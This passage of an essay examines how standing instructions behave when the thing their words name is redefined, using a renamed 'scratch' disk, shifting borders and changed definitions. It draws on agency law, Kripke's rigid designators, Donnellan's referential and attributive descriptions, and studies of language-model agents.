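# Instructions whose referent changes: how an agent should act when the words stay fixed and the thing they name is redefined

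## What an instruction refers to and how that can change

An instruction usually names the thing it is about. The name, boundary, account or definition in it may come to refer to something different before someone else carries it out, even though the wording has not changed. Philosophers of language, lawyers and programmers have each encountered this problem, mostly in separate literatures.

A manager tells a software agent, "Every night, erase the disk named scratch." On Monday the name belongs to disk A, which holds temporary files, and the agent erases disk A. On Wednesday an administrator gives the name to disk B, which holds customer records. The manager has given no new instruction, so the agent must decide that night whether to erase disk A, disk B or nothing.

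The manager here is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it follows. AI developers borrowed the term from law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees to let another, the agent, act for them and under their control, and the agent accepts. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, the principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs do not come from principals, and Claude should treat any instructions inside them as information. The list that matches disk names to disks is one of these inputs. Although it contains no orders, whoever edits it decides what the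 manager's order destroys, so a person with no right to instruct the agent may still be able to redirect it.

"Scratch" is a referring expression, the part of an instruction that picks out a thing, and the thing it picks out is its referent. Descriptions ("the oldest disk"), addresses and account numbers are also referring expressions. Philosophers disagree about how names refer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes two main views, that a name is just a tag for its bearer and that it refers through a description speakers associate with it. The disagreement is partly about whether names are rigid designators, expressions that pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists.

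The link between a referring expression and its referent at a given time is a binding. Saltzer (1978), in *Naming and Binding of Objects*, described how computers make such links. The system keeps a set of bindings, which he called a context, and resolves a name by looking it up there. He warned of "unstable bindings", which change unpredictably between definition and use, so that nobody can be sure of getting the desired object. The scratch disk is an example. But sometimes people want a binding to change. In a case Saltzer gave, a programmer finds that a statistics package relies on an inaccurate mathematical routine, writes a better one, and wants the package to use it wherever it calls the routine by name. An administrator who replaces a worn-out disk and gives the new one the old name is doing much the same thing. The manager could have avoided the problem by using a unique identifier,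 a name that no other object in the system has ever had, but then the nightly job would have stopped on the day disk A wore out.

An instruction's referent can change between the time the principal gives the instruction and the time the agent carries it out. With "erase scratch now", those times are seconds apart. But the manager gives a standing order once and the agent carries it out hundreds of times, and the binding may have changed by any of those nights. Software can fix the referent at the earlier time (early binding) or look it up at the later one (late binding). In American agency law, the Restatement rule reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) makes an agent's authority depend on how it reasonably understands the principal's words and aims "when the agent determines how to act". The agent must therefore judge what the manager wants at the later time, but the rule does not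 require it to use Wednesday's list of names, and Monday's disk is good evidence of what the manager wants.

### Four kinds of referent change

A referent change is a change in what an instruction refers to while its wording stays the same. It can happen in at least four ways.

The thing an instruction refers to may stay the same while its boundaries change. Large sections of the border between Switzerland and Italy follow glacier ridgelines or areas of perpetual snow, and melting has shifted them, according to the BBC's *Switzerland and Italy redraw border due to melting glaciers*. A joint commission drafted a new line in 2023. A crew ordered to maintain the footpaths on the Swiss side would still be working in Switzerland afterwards, but on slightly different ground. Similarly, a computer administrator might enlarge the storage area called scratch until it includes the space that holds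 the customer records. "Keep to the old referent" would be poor advice in that case, because scratch is still the same storage area. The agent would have to remember its old boundaries.

A label can pass from one thing to another, as it does with the disks. Phone numbers do this too. Americans give up about 35 million of them a year, and phone companies then make them available to new customers, according to *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (FCC, 2018), a notice from the US communications regulator. A clinic that has agreed to text test results to a patient's number may therefore be texting a stranger. The FCC (2018) said it was setting up a database of reassigned numbers because callers often do not learn of the change right away.

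A description can keep its meaning while what it refers to changes. After a club elects a new treasurer, "Send the monthly accounts to the treasurer" means sending them to a different person. In 2003 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy could use "the current U.S. president" to pick out George W. Bush, but the phrase stopped referring to him in January 2009. With office-holders, the new referent is nearly always the right one, which is presumably why people use job titles in standing orders.

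The definition of a word can also change. Doctors have traditionally defined obesity by body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. In 2025 an international commission proposed criteria that also use waist measurements and body fat. Hwang and Laiteerapong (2026), in *Beyond BMI*, applied both definitions to American survey data. They found that 43% of US adults (101.3 million people) had obesity in 2021–2023 by BMI, and 61% (143.9 million) by the new criteria. If a health insurer had a standing order to invite "every adult with obesity" for a check-up, adopting the new criteria would make its list much longer even if nobody's weight had changed.

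The new definition also excludes some people whom the old one included. *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort* explains that a raised BMI of 40 or less no longer counts as obesity without another sign of excess fat. The commission also separated clinical obesity, which impairs organs or daily activity, from preclinical obesity, for which it suggested less urgent and less intensive care. An old instruction that adopts the new definition without this advice applies only half of the reform.

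### Who made the change

What the agent should do on Wednesday night depends a lot on who changed the name's referent and why, as well as on the kind of change.

Suppose the manager renamed disk B on purpose, because that was the quickest way to redirect the nightly job to it. She has copied the customer records elsewhere and wants disk B wiped every night from now on. The agent should erase it. Now suppose she renamed the disks during a tidy-up and had forgotten that the nightly job existed. Erasing disk B would then be a disaster she never ordered, so the agent should leave it alone and ask her. The agent couldn't distinguish these two situations from the system's log, which would show the same person typing the same command in both.

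In the original story, the administrator who makes the change is authorised to name disks. It is less clear whether that includes the authority to decide what the manager's agent erases, and workplaces will differ. If disk A had worn out and the administrator had named its replacement "scratch" to keep the nightly job going, the agent would be correct to follow the name. The customer records are strong evidence against that explanation, and an agent that can see them should stop and check. It is even harder to determine who has authority over what a word means. At least 76 professional organisations have endorsed the new definition of obesity, but the insurer's manager may not answer to any of them and may have budgeted for the old number of check-ups.

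An outsider who breaks in and renames the disks has no authority, so the agent should ignore the new names. It should leave disk B alone and report the intrusion, and it can continue erasing disk A if nothing else about that disk has changed. It should also be careful how it asks questions, because if the intruder controls the message system, the intruder may be the one who answers.

A referent can change without anyone deciding to change it. Some computers assign disk names at start-up in the order in which they detect the disks, and a loose cable can alter that order. Nobody chose the new binding, and the agent has no reason to honour it. Other accidental changes do count. Nobody chose to move the Alpine ridgelines, but the two countries had tied their border to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The name "Madagascar"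 once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo applied it to the island because he mistakenly thought others already did, so he helped to replace the referent he was trying to keep. A captain ordered to sail to Madagascar today would be wrong to head for the mainland. Another philosopher, Michael Devitt, explains the shift by the many later occasions on which people used the name in direct contact with the island. If he is right, the change has no exact date, whereas the disk's name changed at a particular start-up.

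### Changed instructions and mistaken beliefs

Two other situations look like referent change but call for different treatment. In one, the principal changes the instruction itself: "from tonight, erase the disk named archive instead". The risk is that the agent keeps acting on the old words. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built dialogues in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, and scored eight language models on the task that remained at the end. The models fully solved between 58% and 64% of cases when given the final task directly, but only 18% to 26% when they had to recover it from the most heavily revised dialogues. The revisions lowered scores more than the length of the dialogues did. Models averaged 0.778 when given the task in a single message, 0.734 in dialogues with just as many turns as the revised ones but no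 revisions, and 0.469 in the revised dialogues. Everything the models needed was in the conversation, whereas the manager's agent could reread its whole conversation with her and find nothing about what happened on Wednesday.

In the other situation, the referent stays the same but people are wrong about what it is. The boundary between North and South Carolina is an example, unlike the Alpine border. Surveyors began marking it in 1735, many of the markers later disappeared, and the two states worked together to find where the line had run. "We haven't changed the line," an official told the radio station WFAE (2013), which also spoke to a man who had bought a petrol station in what he thought was South Carolina. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Reestablishment of North Carolina‑South Carolina boundary* also states that the boundary "has not changed". On this account, an order to deliver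 only within South Carolina had never covered the petrol station, and drivers had been misapplying it for two decades.

That settles what the order meant, but it helps less in deciding what to do about everyone who relied on the mistake. UNC Media Hub counted 19 homes that switched states, and one homeowner asked whether the line had changed. The legislature still had to choose a date from which the unchanged line would count. It chose January 1, 2017 for most purposes and set a separate date for property tax.

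AI agents also make this kind of mistake when no markers are lost. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave eight models office tasks of several steps, such as finding a customer's account, logging a note on it and then updating its renewal date. The right account stayed the same throughout, but in 18% of the tasks that agents began on the right item, they later acted on a wrong one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this "binding drift", although the agents lost track of a binding that hadn't changed.

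### Keep, follow or ask

When the words of an agent's instruction stay fixed but the thing they name has changed, the agent's simplest options are to keep the old referent, follow the new one, or stop and ask.

If the agent keeps the old referent on Wednesday night, it saves the customer records. But doing so is useless if disk A has worn out, and harmful if the administrator took the name off disk A because the payroll is now stored there. Following the new referent is right in the treasurer example but would be disastrous for disk B.

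In a further experiment, Suresh Babu and Indukuri planted a wrong item at the start of each task and compared ways of handling it. Agents took 907 wrong actions with no safeguard, 2,746 when the software locked in the first binding, and 189 when a second model reread the original request before each action. This is strong evidence against keeping a first binding that nobody has checked. It is weaker evidence for looking the name up again, because the right item never changed in these tests, and in the disk case a fresh reading of "erase the disk named scratch" leads to disk B. Rereading also increased needless requests for clarification from 743 to 2,056 and reduced the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.2% to 25.2%.

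Anthropic tells Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", and also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. With the scratch disk, the harder problem is noticing that there is anything to ask about, because on Wednesday night exactly one disk has the name and the lookup succeeds. An agent will see a reason to stop only if it recorded which disk had the name on Monday, or if it checks what is on disk B before erasing it.

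## Rigid and descriptive reference

Wednesday's renaming changed which disk the manager's order was about because she had written "erase the disk named scratch" rather than "erase disk A". The standard account of this difference comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who set it out in three lectures at Princeton in January 1970. In *Naming and Necessity*, the book of those lectures, he called an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same object in every possible situation, though the object need not exist in all of them. He argued that names are rigid and that most descriptions are not.

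His test is easy to apply. "The US President in 1970" picks out Richard Nixon, but someone else, such as Hubert Humphrey, could have been President in 1970, whereas nobody other than Nixon could have been Nixon.

A possible situation, in this sense, is only a way things might have gone. Kripke compared possible situations to the thirty-six ways two dice can land. One of these happens, and we can work out the odds without supposing that thirty-five other pairs of dice exist somewhere else.

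The name "Nixon" is rigid even though Nixon's parents might have given him a different name, because we still use our own word "Nixon" to talk about him when we describe that situation. A name can also be rigid when several people share it. "Aristotle" may mean the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, and Kripke's question arises only once the context has settled which of them the speaker means.

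### The modal argument

Kripke was arguing against a view he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name is short for a description. On that view "Aristotle" might mean "the teacher of Alexander". The argument against it is called modal because it turns on what might have been the case, and it has three premises:

Premise 1: If "Aristotle" means the same as "the teacher of Alexander", the two expressions pick out the same person in every possible situation.

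Premise 2: "The teacher of Alexander" picks out different people in different possible situations, because someone else might have had the job.

Premise 3: "Aristotle" picks out the same man in every possible situation in which he exists.

Conclusion: "Aristotle" does not mean the same as "the teacher of Alexander".

The first two premises are hard to deny for a description of this kind, though a few descriptions are rigid. "The successor of 2", for example, picks out the number 3 whatever happens. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Kripke's evidence for it is how people talk. Most people would accept that Aristotle might never have gone into teaching, and they would describe that situation as one in which Aristotle did something else, not as one in which some other man was Aristotle.

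John Searle had suggested that no single achievement is essential to being Aristotle, but that Aristotle must have had at least one of the properties people commonly attribute to him. Kripke thought this was false too, because Hitler would still have been Hitler if he had spent all his days quietly in Linz and done none of the things he is known for.

A defender of descriptions has a better reply, based on a distinction of Russell's. The sentence "the teacher of Alexander might not have taught Alexander" has two readings. The first is that somebody could have both taught Alexander and not taught him, which is absurd. The second is that the man who in fact taught Alexander might not have, which is true. Logicians say that the description has narrow scope on the first reading and wide scope on the second. So perhaps "Aristotle" is a description that English speakers always give wide scope.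 The British philosopher Michael Dummett went further and treated Kripke's doctrine as merely a convention of this sort.

Kripke answered that names behave the same way in sentences too simple to have two scopes. "Aristotle was fond of dogs" contains no "might" for a description to take wide scope over, but we can still ask which possible situations the sentence would describe correctly. Suppose that someone else had been the last great philosopher of antiquity and had doted on his dogs. That man's fondness for dogs would not make the sentence true of that situation. Kripke also imagined one person saying that Aristotle was fond of dogs and another replying that this isn't the case, though it might have been. The "might" applies to the first speaker's whole statement, and still only Aristotle's feelings about dogs matter.

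These arguments seem to have persuaded most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, though Dummett modified his position and others have since built more elaborate versions of it. A defender of descriptions can also avoid the modal argument by making the description rigid, as in "the person who taught Alexander in the actual world", and saying that the name means that. Premise 2 is then false. So the modal argument shows that names are not ordinary descriptions, whose referents vary, but leaves open whether they are descriptions of some special kind. The first result is the useful one for a person writing instructions, because "Disk A" will keep referring to disk A whether it is a bare tag or a description tied to a single situation.

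### Expressions as functions

Logicians put all this more compactly by treating an expression as a function, a rule that takes a possible situation and returns an object. Write *t*(*w*) for the object that expression *t* picks out in situation *w*. Then *t* is rigid when the function is constant, that is, when *t*(*w*) = *t*(*v*) for any two situations *w* and *v*. (If the object is missing from some situations, the function may have no value there.)

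The modal argument now takes two lines. Suppose a name *n* is constant and a description *d* is not, so that *d*(*w*) ≠ *d*(*v*) for some pair of situations *w* and *v*. Then *n* and *d* are different functions, because if they were the same, *d* would be constant too. Linglib, a library of linguistic theory written in the proof language Lean, contains this as a theorem, so a computer has checked that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The rigidity of names is one of those assumptions, so the proof doesn't settle whether Kripke's judgements about Aristotle are right.

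A second, more informative theorem in the library establishes that an expression is rigid if and only if the choice between wide and narrow scope never makes a difference. A rigid expression is a constant function, so it returns the same object wherever it is evaluated, and scope can't matter. For the converse, suppose that *t* picks out one object in the actual situation and another in situation *w*, and consider the property of being identical to the first object. With wide scope, we carry the first object over to *w* and ask whether it has that property, and it does. With narrow scope, we ask about the object *t* picks out in *w*, which doesn't have it. So any expression that isn't rigid has two readings that disagree somewhere. A careful drafter can specify which reading to use, but both readings remain as long as the expression can change its referent.

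### From possible situations to times

Kripke defined rigidity in terms of how things might have been, so applying it to the manager's problem, where things change from Monday to Wednesday, means extending it to times. The mathematics allows this because the proofs work for any set of points at which one can evaluate an expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies rigidity to times, using the example of "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky", which picks out Venus at some times and a comet when one outshines Venus. "Hesperus", an old name for Venus, picks out Venus at all times.

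This step assumes that a single object exists on both days for "disk A" to pick out. Philosophers who think that objects are series of momentary stages will not accept this without qualification. Most people will accept it for a disk, at least until a technician starts replacing the parts. Kripke similarly noted that we are content to call a table the same one if we replace a single chip of wood, but that it seems to be a different table if we replace too many. He doubted that this vagueness would ever go away completely.

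Keeping the same referent over time is also different from keeping it across possible situations. "The US President in 1970" is not rigid, since Humphrey might have been President, but it picks out Nixon no matter when someone uses it. Adding a date to a description fixes its referent over time without turning it into a name. An order to erase "the disk that had the name scratch on Monday" would still have referred to the same disk after Wednesday's renaming.

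The table below shows what three expressions refer to in the scratch disk story. The last column shows what they would refer to if somebody had also moved the temporary files to a third disk, disk C, on Tuesday.

| Expression | Monday | Wednesday | Wednesday, if the temporary files had moved to disk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| disk A | disk A | disk A | disk A |
| the disk named scratch | disk A | disk B | disk B |
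| the disk holding temporary files | disk A | disk A | disk C |

On Monday all three expressions refer to the same disk, so nobody watching the agent that night could tell which expression it was following. The third refers to the same disk on both days only because nobody moved the files. An engineer who tested it on those two days might wrongly conclude that it was as stable as "disk A".

"The disk named scratch" is a description that mentions a name, whereas "erase scratch" uses the name. If the manager uses "scratch" as a proper name on Monday, what she says then is about disk A, and it remains about disk A after the administrator changes the office's language on Wednesday. Kripke made the same point about arithmetic. People might have used "two plus two equals four" to mean that seven is even, but that doesn't make it an open question whether two plus two equals four. Software usually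 cannot distinguish using a name from mentioning it. It stores a string and looks it up, so it handles "erase scratch" exactly as it handles "erase the disk named scratch".

### Using a description to fix a referent

People often introduce a name with a description. Kripke argued that the description can fix the name's referent without giving its meaning. This was his answer to the apparent problem that a name introduced this way means what the description means.

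Kripke's main example is the metre. Suppose someone defines one metre as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time. "The length of the stick at that time" is not rigid, because the stick would have been longer if it had been hotter then. "One metre" is rigid, because the person used the stick to pick out a particular length and from then on uses "one metre" for that length. She can therefore say that if somebody had heated the stick, it would not have been one metre long. She could not sensibly say this if "one metre" meant "whatever length the stick has". The same goes for the planet Neptune. If the astronomer Leverrier named it before anyone had seen it, he must have named it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. He could still believe that if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would not have disturbed those orbits.

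Fixing a referent means evaluating the description once, in the situation where the name is given, and then using the constant function that returns the object the description picked out. The philosopher David Kaplan proposed an operator, "dthat", which does this to any description. Early binding in software works in much the same way.

The difference matters most for a label that someone sets once and other people use for years. Suppose the administrator originally chose which disk to call scratch by asking which one held the temporary files. On that day "scratch holds temporary files" was bound to be true, and the administrator knew it without looking at the disk again. Five years later the temporary files are on another machine and somebody keeps research data on disk A. If the description only fixed the referent, disk A is still scratch, but the order to erase it every night is no longer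 safe, because it made sense only while the disk held temporary files. Nobody can tell this from the word "scratch". The office's documentation may not help either, since an entry that reads "scratch: disk for temporary files" could be a rule about what the label means or a note on how somebody once chose the disk.

In *Descriptive Names and Shifty Characters*, Savage argues that names like "Jack the Ripper" are rigid, but that the description goes on helping to determine their referent after the naming. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a series of murders. Suppose they had jailed the wrong man and everyone had called him Jack the Ripper for years. When the truth came out, he would demand that people stop, and they would give the name to the real murderer. To Savage, this suggests that the description still affects whom the name refers to. But people would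 not reinterpret everything they had said in the meantime. If a prison guard had remarked that Jack was very polite, we would not call the remark false because the real murderer was rude.

Kripke could explain the example more simply by saying that the name belonged to the murderer all along and the public misapplied it. The guard's remark would then be true only in the loose sense that it was true of the man the guard had in mind. This seems to cover the example, but Savage is right that when people introduce a label for a purpose and find it on something that doesn't serve that purpose, they tend to move the label and don't think of themselves as changing the language. An administrator does this when taking the name "scratch" off a disk full of research data.

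### The Madagascar problem

Kripke also offered a picture of how a name passes from one speaker to another. Somebody gives a thing a name, other people pick the name up, and each new user intends to refer to whatever the previous user referred to. A chain of uses then leads back to the thing. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention and starts a new chain. The picture explains how people can talk about Richard Feynman when all they could tell you about him is that he was a physicist or something.

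Gareth Evans raised the best-known objection in 1973. In his Madagascar example, Marco Polo meant to follow local usage, and the people who learned the name from him meant to follow his. The chain is unbroken, so "Madagascar" should still refer to part of the African mainland, but it refers to the island. Evans also imagined a case in which someone accidentally swaps two babies after their mothers have named them. The man everyone knows as Jack then has a name that was first given to the other baby.

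Evans argued that whatever gives a word its meaning has to keep operating afterwards, and that no separate mechanism preserves the meaning. He proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it. In his example, which the University of Washington lecture notes *Evans* go through in detail, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village for good. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the oldest villagers wrongly take him for Turnip. After they die, the name refers to the hermit if the younger villagers' beliefs about "Turnip" come almost entirely from him. But if the old people passed on plenty of stories about the youth, it may still be the youth's name, and villagers who learned the truth would say that the hermit wasn't Turnip after all.

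Kripke replied briefly in the addenda to *Naming and Necessity*. He wrote that we use names to talk to one another, and that everyone's present intention to refer to the island overrides the distant link to native usage. He left the details for further work. In a discussion published in 1974, which Noonan quotes at length in *The Problem of Reference Change*, he suggested how the change might happen. A man sees Jones raking leaves, mistakes him for Smith and says, "Smith is raking leaves." He doesn't realise that his general intention to use "Smith" for Smith conflicts with his particular intention to talk about the man in front of him. If a whole community kept making the same mistake, the particular intention could become a habit and displace the general one.

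Michael Devitt gives a fuller answer along these lines by appealing to the many later uses of the name in contact with the island. In his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he describes a name as "multiply grounded" in its bearer. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, illustrates the theory with Diogo Dias, a Portuguese captain who came upon the island around 1500. (Dias actually called it Saint Lawrence, but Michaelson simplifies the history and supposes that he used "Madagascar" on his maps.) When Dias says "Madagascar", two thoughts underlie his use of the word, one inherited through the name and about the mainland, the other about the land he can see. Each such use weakens the name's connection to the mainland, and after enough of them the name comes to refer to the island.

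Michaelson objects that Devitt's theory is in effect a voting scheme, and that to tell how many new uses are enough to change what a name refers to, we would need to know how much to discount old uses and how much extra weight to give to uses by people looking at the island. He also dislikes the theory's implication that sailors who had lived on the island for months and successfully used the name to coordinate their work there would still have been saying false things about a part of Africa they had never meant to mention.

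In his own defence of the causal theory, Michaelson gives up an assumption that most people on both sides had made, that the facts which determine what an utterance refers to must already be in place when the speaker speaks. Other events acquire some of their properties later. For example, Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" helped to establish scat singing as a style only because other singers took it up afterwards. Similarly, a misapplied name counts as an unintentional naming if it turns out to be the first significant step towards a settled practice, and otherwise is just a mistake. Michaelson is inclined to credit Dias rather than Polo with the unintentional naming, because Polo never saw the island and had no way of thinking about it. He also prefers to say that Dias's early utterances belonged to both the old practice and the new one, so there is no single answer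 to what they referred to.

This avoids the vote-counting, but it would be little help to someone who had to act on one of those utterances at the time. A sailor ordered to "return to Madagascar" in 1501 could not have consulted the next century's maps.

Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, traced the name's history and placed the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. He also tried to explain why "Madagascar" changed its referent when "Gödel", in one of Kripke's examples, does not. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness theorems, famous results in logic, and that his friend Kurt Gödel stole them. Kripke thought that someone who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorems still uses the name to refer to Gödel, not Schmidt. Burgess distinguished *de re* beliefs and intentions, which concern a particular thing, from *de dicto* ones, which concern whatever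 fits certain words. After Polo, people had direct or indirect contact with the island and had intentions about that very place. The person who has heard of the theorems has had no contact with Schmidt and has at most a *de dicto* intention to talk about whoever proved them. On Burgess's account, only *de re* intentions are strong enough to change what a name refers to.

Noonan objects that contact can't be essential. Leverrier could name a planet by description before anyone had seen it, so a community could presumably shift a name by description too. In Noonan's view, "Gödel" still refers to Gödel because its users see themselves as members of a community and intend to conform to one another's usage. But a speaker who thinks that way also has a correct description available, such as "the man under whose name the theorems were published". Noonan concludes that Kripke's side has no obvious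 way to explain both examples. He may be asking too much of Kripke, who said he was giving a picture and not a theory, but the complaint is fair against anyone who wants rules precise enough for a machine to apply.

In the newest reply, *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, Sainsbury (2025) argues that a name cannot change its referent. On his account, Polo tried to join an existing practice and failed, and his error started a new name with the same spelling. David Hume and the philosopher David Kaplan share what Sainsbury calls a generic name, "David", but each has his own specific name, and only specific names refer to anything. A computer's list of disk names contains generic names in this sense. It can record that the spelling "scratch" now leads to disk B, but not that this is a different name from the one the manager used on Monday.

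These theories disagree less than one might expect about old orders. On all of them, an order given in the year 1200 to sail to Madagascar was about the mainland, and an order given today is about the island. They disagree about orders from the years of confusion in between. So if an instruction uses a proper name, it helps to find out when the principal gave or last renewed it, and what people around the principal were using the name for at that time. Later changes in usage don't alter an order that belonged wholly to the old practice. With a disk name, the system's log will usually show the minute at which the binding changed, but not when the staff began to use "scratch" to mean something else.

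### What the words pick out and what the agent should do

Kripke's distinction, once extended to times, explains why "the disk named scratch" picks out disk B on Wednesday night, while "disk A" would still have picked out disk A. It doesn't follow that the agent should erase disk B, or that the manager would have been safer with a rigid expression. A rigid name protects an order against relabelling but not against changes in the thing itself, so an order to erase "disk A" would have destroyed the payroll if that was now stored there.

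"The disk holding temporary files" does better in both cases, because its referent depends on the fact that made erasing harmless. But the description also fits a disk that holds both temporary files and customer records, and erasing that disk would do harm. The manager needs an expression whose referent changes only when she would want it to, and she may not have thought about which changes those are.

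The function for "the disk named scratch" returns disk A for Monday and disk B for Wednesday, and both values are correct. Which day the agent should put in depends on how the manager was using the phrase. She may have used it only as a convenient way to point out disk A, as the philosopher Keith Donnellan noticed people often do with descriptions, or she may have meant it as a rule for choosing a disk each night. The agent can't tell which from her wording alone, because she would have typed the same words either way.

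## Orders about one particular thing and orders about whatever fits

The manager might have meant either of two things by "the disk named scratch", and they differ in the same way as Burgess's *de re* and *de dicto* intentions. A *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") order is about one particular thing, and a *de dicto* ("about what is said") order is about whatever fits the words.

Suppose a town clerk tells a security firm, "Guard the mayor's house every night." Ames is mayor on Monday, and Brook takes over on Wednesday. If the order was de re, the guards should still be outside Ames's house on Wednesday night. If it was de dicto, they should have moved to Brook's.

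Logicians can show the difference by where they put the word "mayor". Mayor(*x*, *t*) means "*x* is mayor at time *t*", Guard(*x*, *t*) means "the firm guards *x*'s house at time *t*", and Order(...) means "the clerk orders that ...". ∃*x* means "there is someone, *x*, such that", ∀*t* means "for every night *t*", and ∧ means "and". Assume that the town has exactly one mayor at a time.

De re: ∃*x* [Mayor(*x*, Monday) ∧ Order(∀*t* Guard(*x*, *t*))]

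De dicto: Order(∀*t* ∃*x* [Mayor(*x*, *t*) ∧ Guard(*x*, *t*)])

In the first formula, "mayor" is outside the order. It helps us say whom the order is about, but being mayor is not part of what the clerk asked for. In the second, "mayor" is inside the order, so the firm has to check every night who the mayor is.

It would be easy to conclude that de dicto orders always follow later changes, but they don't:

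Order(∃*x* [Mayor(*x*, Monday) ∧ ∀*t* Guard(*x*, *t*)])

The clerk might give this order on the morning after an election, before she has heard who won. She has nobody in particular in mind, so the order isn't de re. Yet the firm must find out who is mayor on Monday and guard that person from then on, whatever happens on Wednesday. So whether a principal has a particular thing in mind is a separate question from whether the agent should use early or late binding.

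These formulas also contain a second description that is easy to miss, because "the mayor's house" depends on "the mayor". If Ames moves house while still in office, guards under an order about Ames go to his new address, while guards under an order about the building stay outside the house he has left.

### Using a description to point and using it as a condition

The formulas don't explain what makes an order de re or de dicto. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), Donnellan looked for the answer in how a speaker uses a description. In the attributive use, the speaker is talking about whoever or whatever fits the description. In the referential use, the speaker already has a particular person or thing in mind and uses the description to get the audience to pick it out, so a name or a different description would do just as well. People who find Smith's body and say "Smith's murderer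 is insane" mean whoever killed him, but people who say the same words while watching Jones behave oddly on trial for the murder mean Jones, even if he is innocent.

Donnellan applied this to the order "Bring me the book on the table". Used referentially, to ask for a particular book, the order can succeed even if there is no book on the table. An assistant who finds a book beside the table can bring it and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant, and it may be. Suppose instead that the speaker has no particular book in mind, but has just heard that someone left a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should ever go. If the table is bare, nobody can obey the order, because no book from anywhere else could be the right one.

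In Donnellan's examples nothing fits the description, but when a referent changes, something does fit and may be the wrong thing. Suppose an assistant is told to bring the book on the table, but before the assistant arrives, someone moves that book to a shelf and puts a dictionary in its place. The assistant should bring the book from the shelf if the description was used referentially, and the dictionary if it was used attributively. An assistant who wrongly brings the dictionary won't notice the mistake, because there is still a book on the table.

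An attributive description can also pick out someone the speaker has never thought of. Donnellan said that someone who predicted in 1960 that the 1964 Republican presidential candidate would be a conservative was not talking about Barry Goldwater, although Goldwater became the candidate. Similarly, a clerk who orders guards for "next year's mayor" has given no order about Brook, even if Brook gets the guards.

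The clerk knew on Monday that Ames was mayor, so she may have meant Ames. Donnellan held that this sort of belief makes a referential use likely but does not settle the matter, because the use depends on the speaker's intentions on the occasion, which the grammar does not show. Someone convinced of Jones's guilt can still argue that anyone who killed Smith so horribly must be insane, and will have been right if the real murderer, whoever it is, is insane. Conversely, a visitor who believes that the man on the throne is a usurper can ask the man's followers whether "the king" is in his countinghouse, and succeed in asking about that man.

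The usurper example also shows that a referential use isn't quite the same as the de re reading. The de re formula can be true only of someone who was mayor on Monday. If the clerk mistakes the deputy for the mayor and uses "the mayor" to point him out, her referential order is about the deputy, but the formula is not true of him.

### What the speaker refers to and what the words refer to

Kripke accepted that people use descriptions in the ways Donnellan said, but in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) he denied that this is enough to show that descriptions have two meanings. He distinguished the semantic referent, which the words pick out under the conventions of the language, from the speaker's referent, which is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. The university lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* introduce the distinction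 with his example of a burglar who says "The cops are around the corner" and means that it is time to leave, although the words themselves don't mean that.

Similarly, a guest who says "the man over there drinking champagne" about a man with a glass of water has referred to the water drinker, even though the words themselves don't refer to him. Kripke supported this by imagining a community with a rule that descriptions pick out only what fits them. Its members would still misjudge what was in people's glasses and still make themselves understood. So the fact that English speakers also make themselves understood this way can't by itself prove that English follows a different rule. This seems right, but it only removes one argument that English descriptions have a referential meaning and doesn't show that they lack one.

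Kripke's distinction splits the question of whether an assistant obeyed an order into whether it did what the speaker meant and whether it did what the words required. An assistant who brings the book from beside the table has done the first but not the second. Donnellan and Kripke would agree about which book the speaker wanted, so an assistant who works for the speaker and can identify that book can act without settling their disagreement. The disagreement matters more to people who have only the words, such as an auditor reading the order a year later.

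The distinction also applies to the manager. If she used her words on Monday to talk about disk A, then disk A is still the disk she meant on Wednesday night. But Kripke also described a simpler case, in which a speaker intends only to talk about whatever the words pick out. If that was the manager's intention, she had no other disk in mind for the agent to identify.

### Fodor's third reading

In her doctoral thesis, *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts*, Fodor (1970) noticed that the choice between "this thing" and "whatever fits" combines two questions. One is whether a wish concerns a particular thing. The other is whether the person with the wish would accept the description of what they want, or whether it comes only from whoever is reporting the wish.

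Fodor's main example was "Charley wants to buy a coat like Bill's". Charley may have picked out one coat, or he may be happy with any coat of that kind. He may have seen Bill's coat and admired it, or he may never have met Bill, in which case the speaker has noticed the resemblance. These two distinctions are independent, so the sentence has four readings. Fodor said that "Charley wants to buy an inexpensive coat" works the same way.

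On the third reading, Charley has decided what kind of coat he wants, any coat of that kind will do, and he has no idea that such coats are inexpensive. The wish isn't de re, because there is no particular coat. It isn't de dicto either, because he isn't looking for something cheap. Szabó, in *Specific, Yet Opaque*, writes the difference using two situations: *w*, the actual one, and *w*′, any situation in which the wish comes true. (He calls the shopper Mary.)

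De dicto: in *w*, Mary wants [in *w*′, to buy a coat that is inexpensive in *w*′]

Third reading: in *w*, Mary wants [in *w*′, to buy a coat that is inexpensive in *w*]

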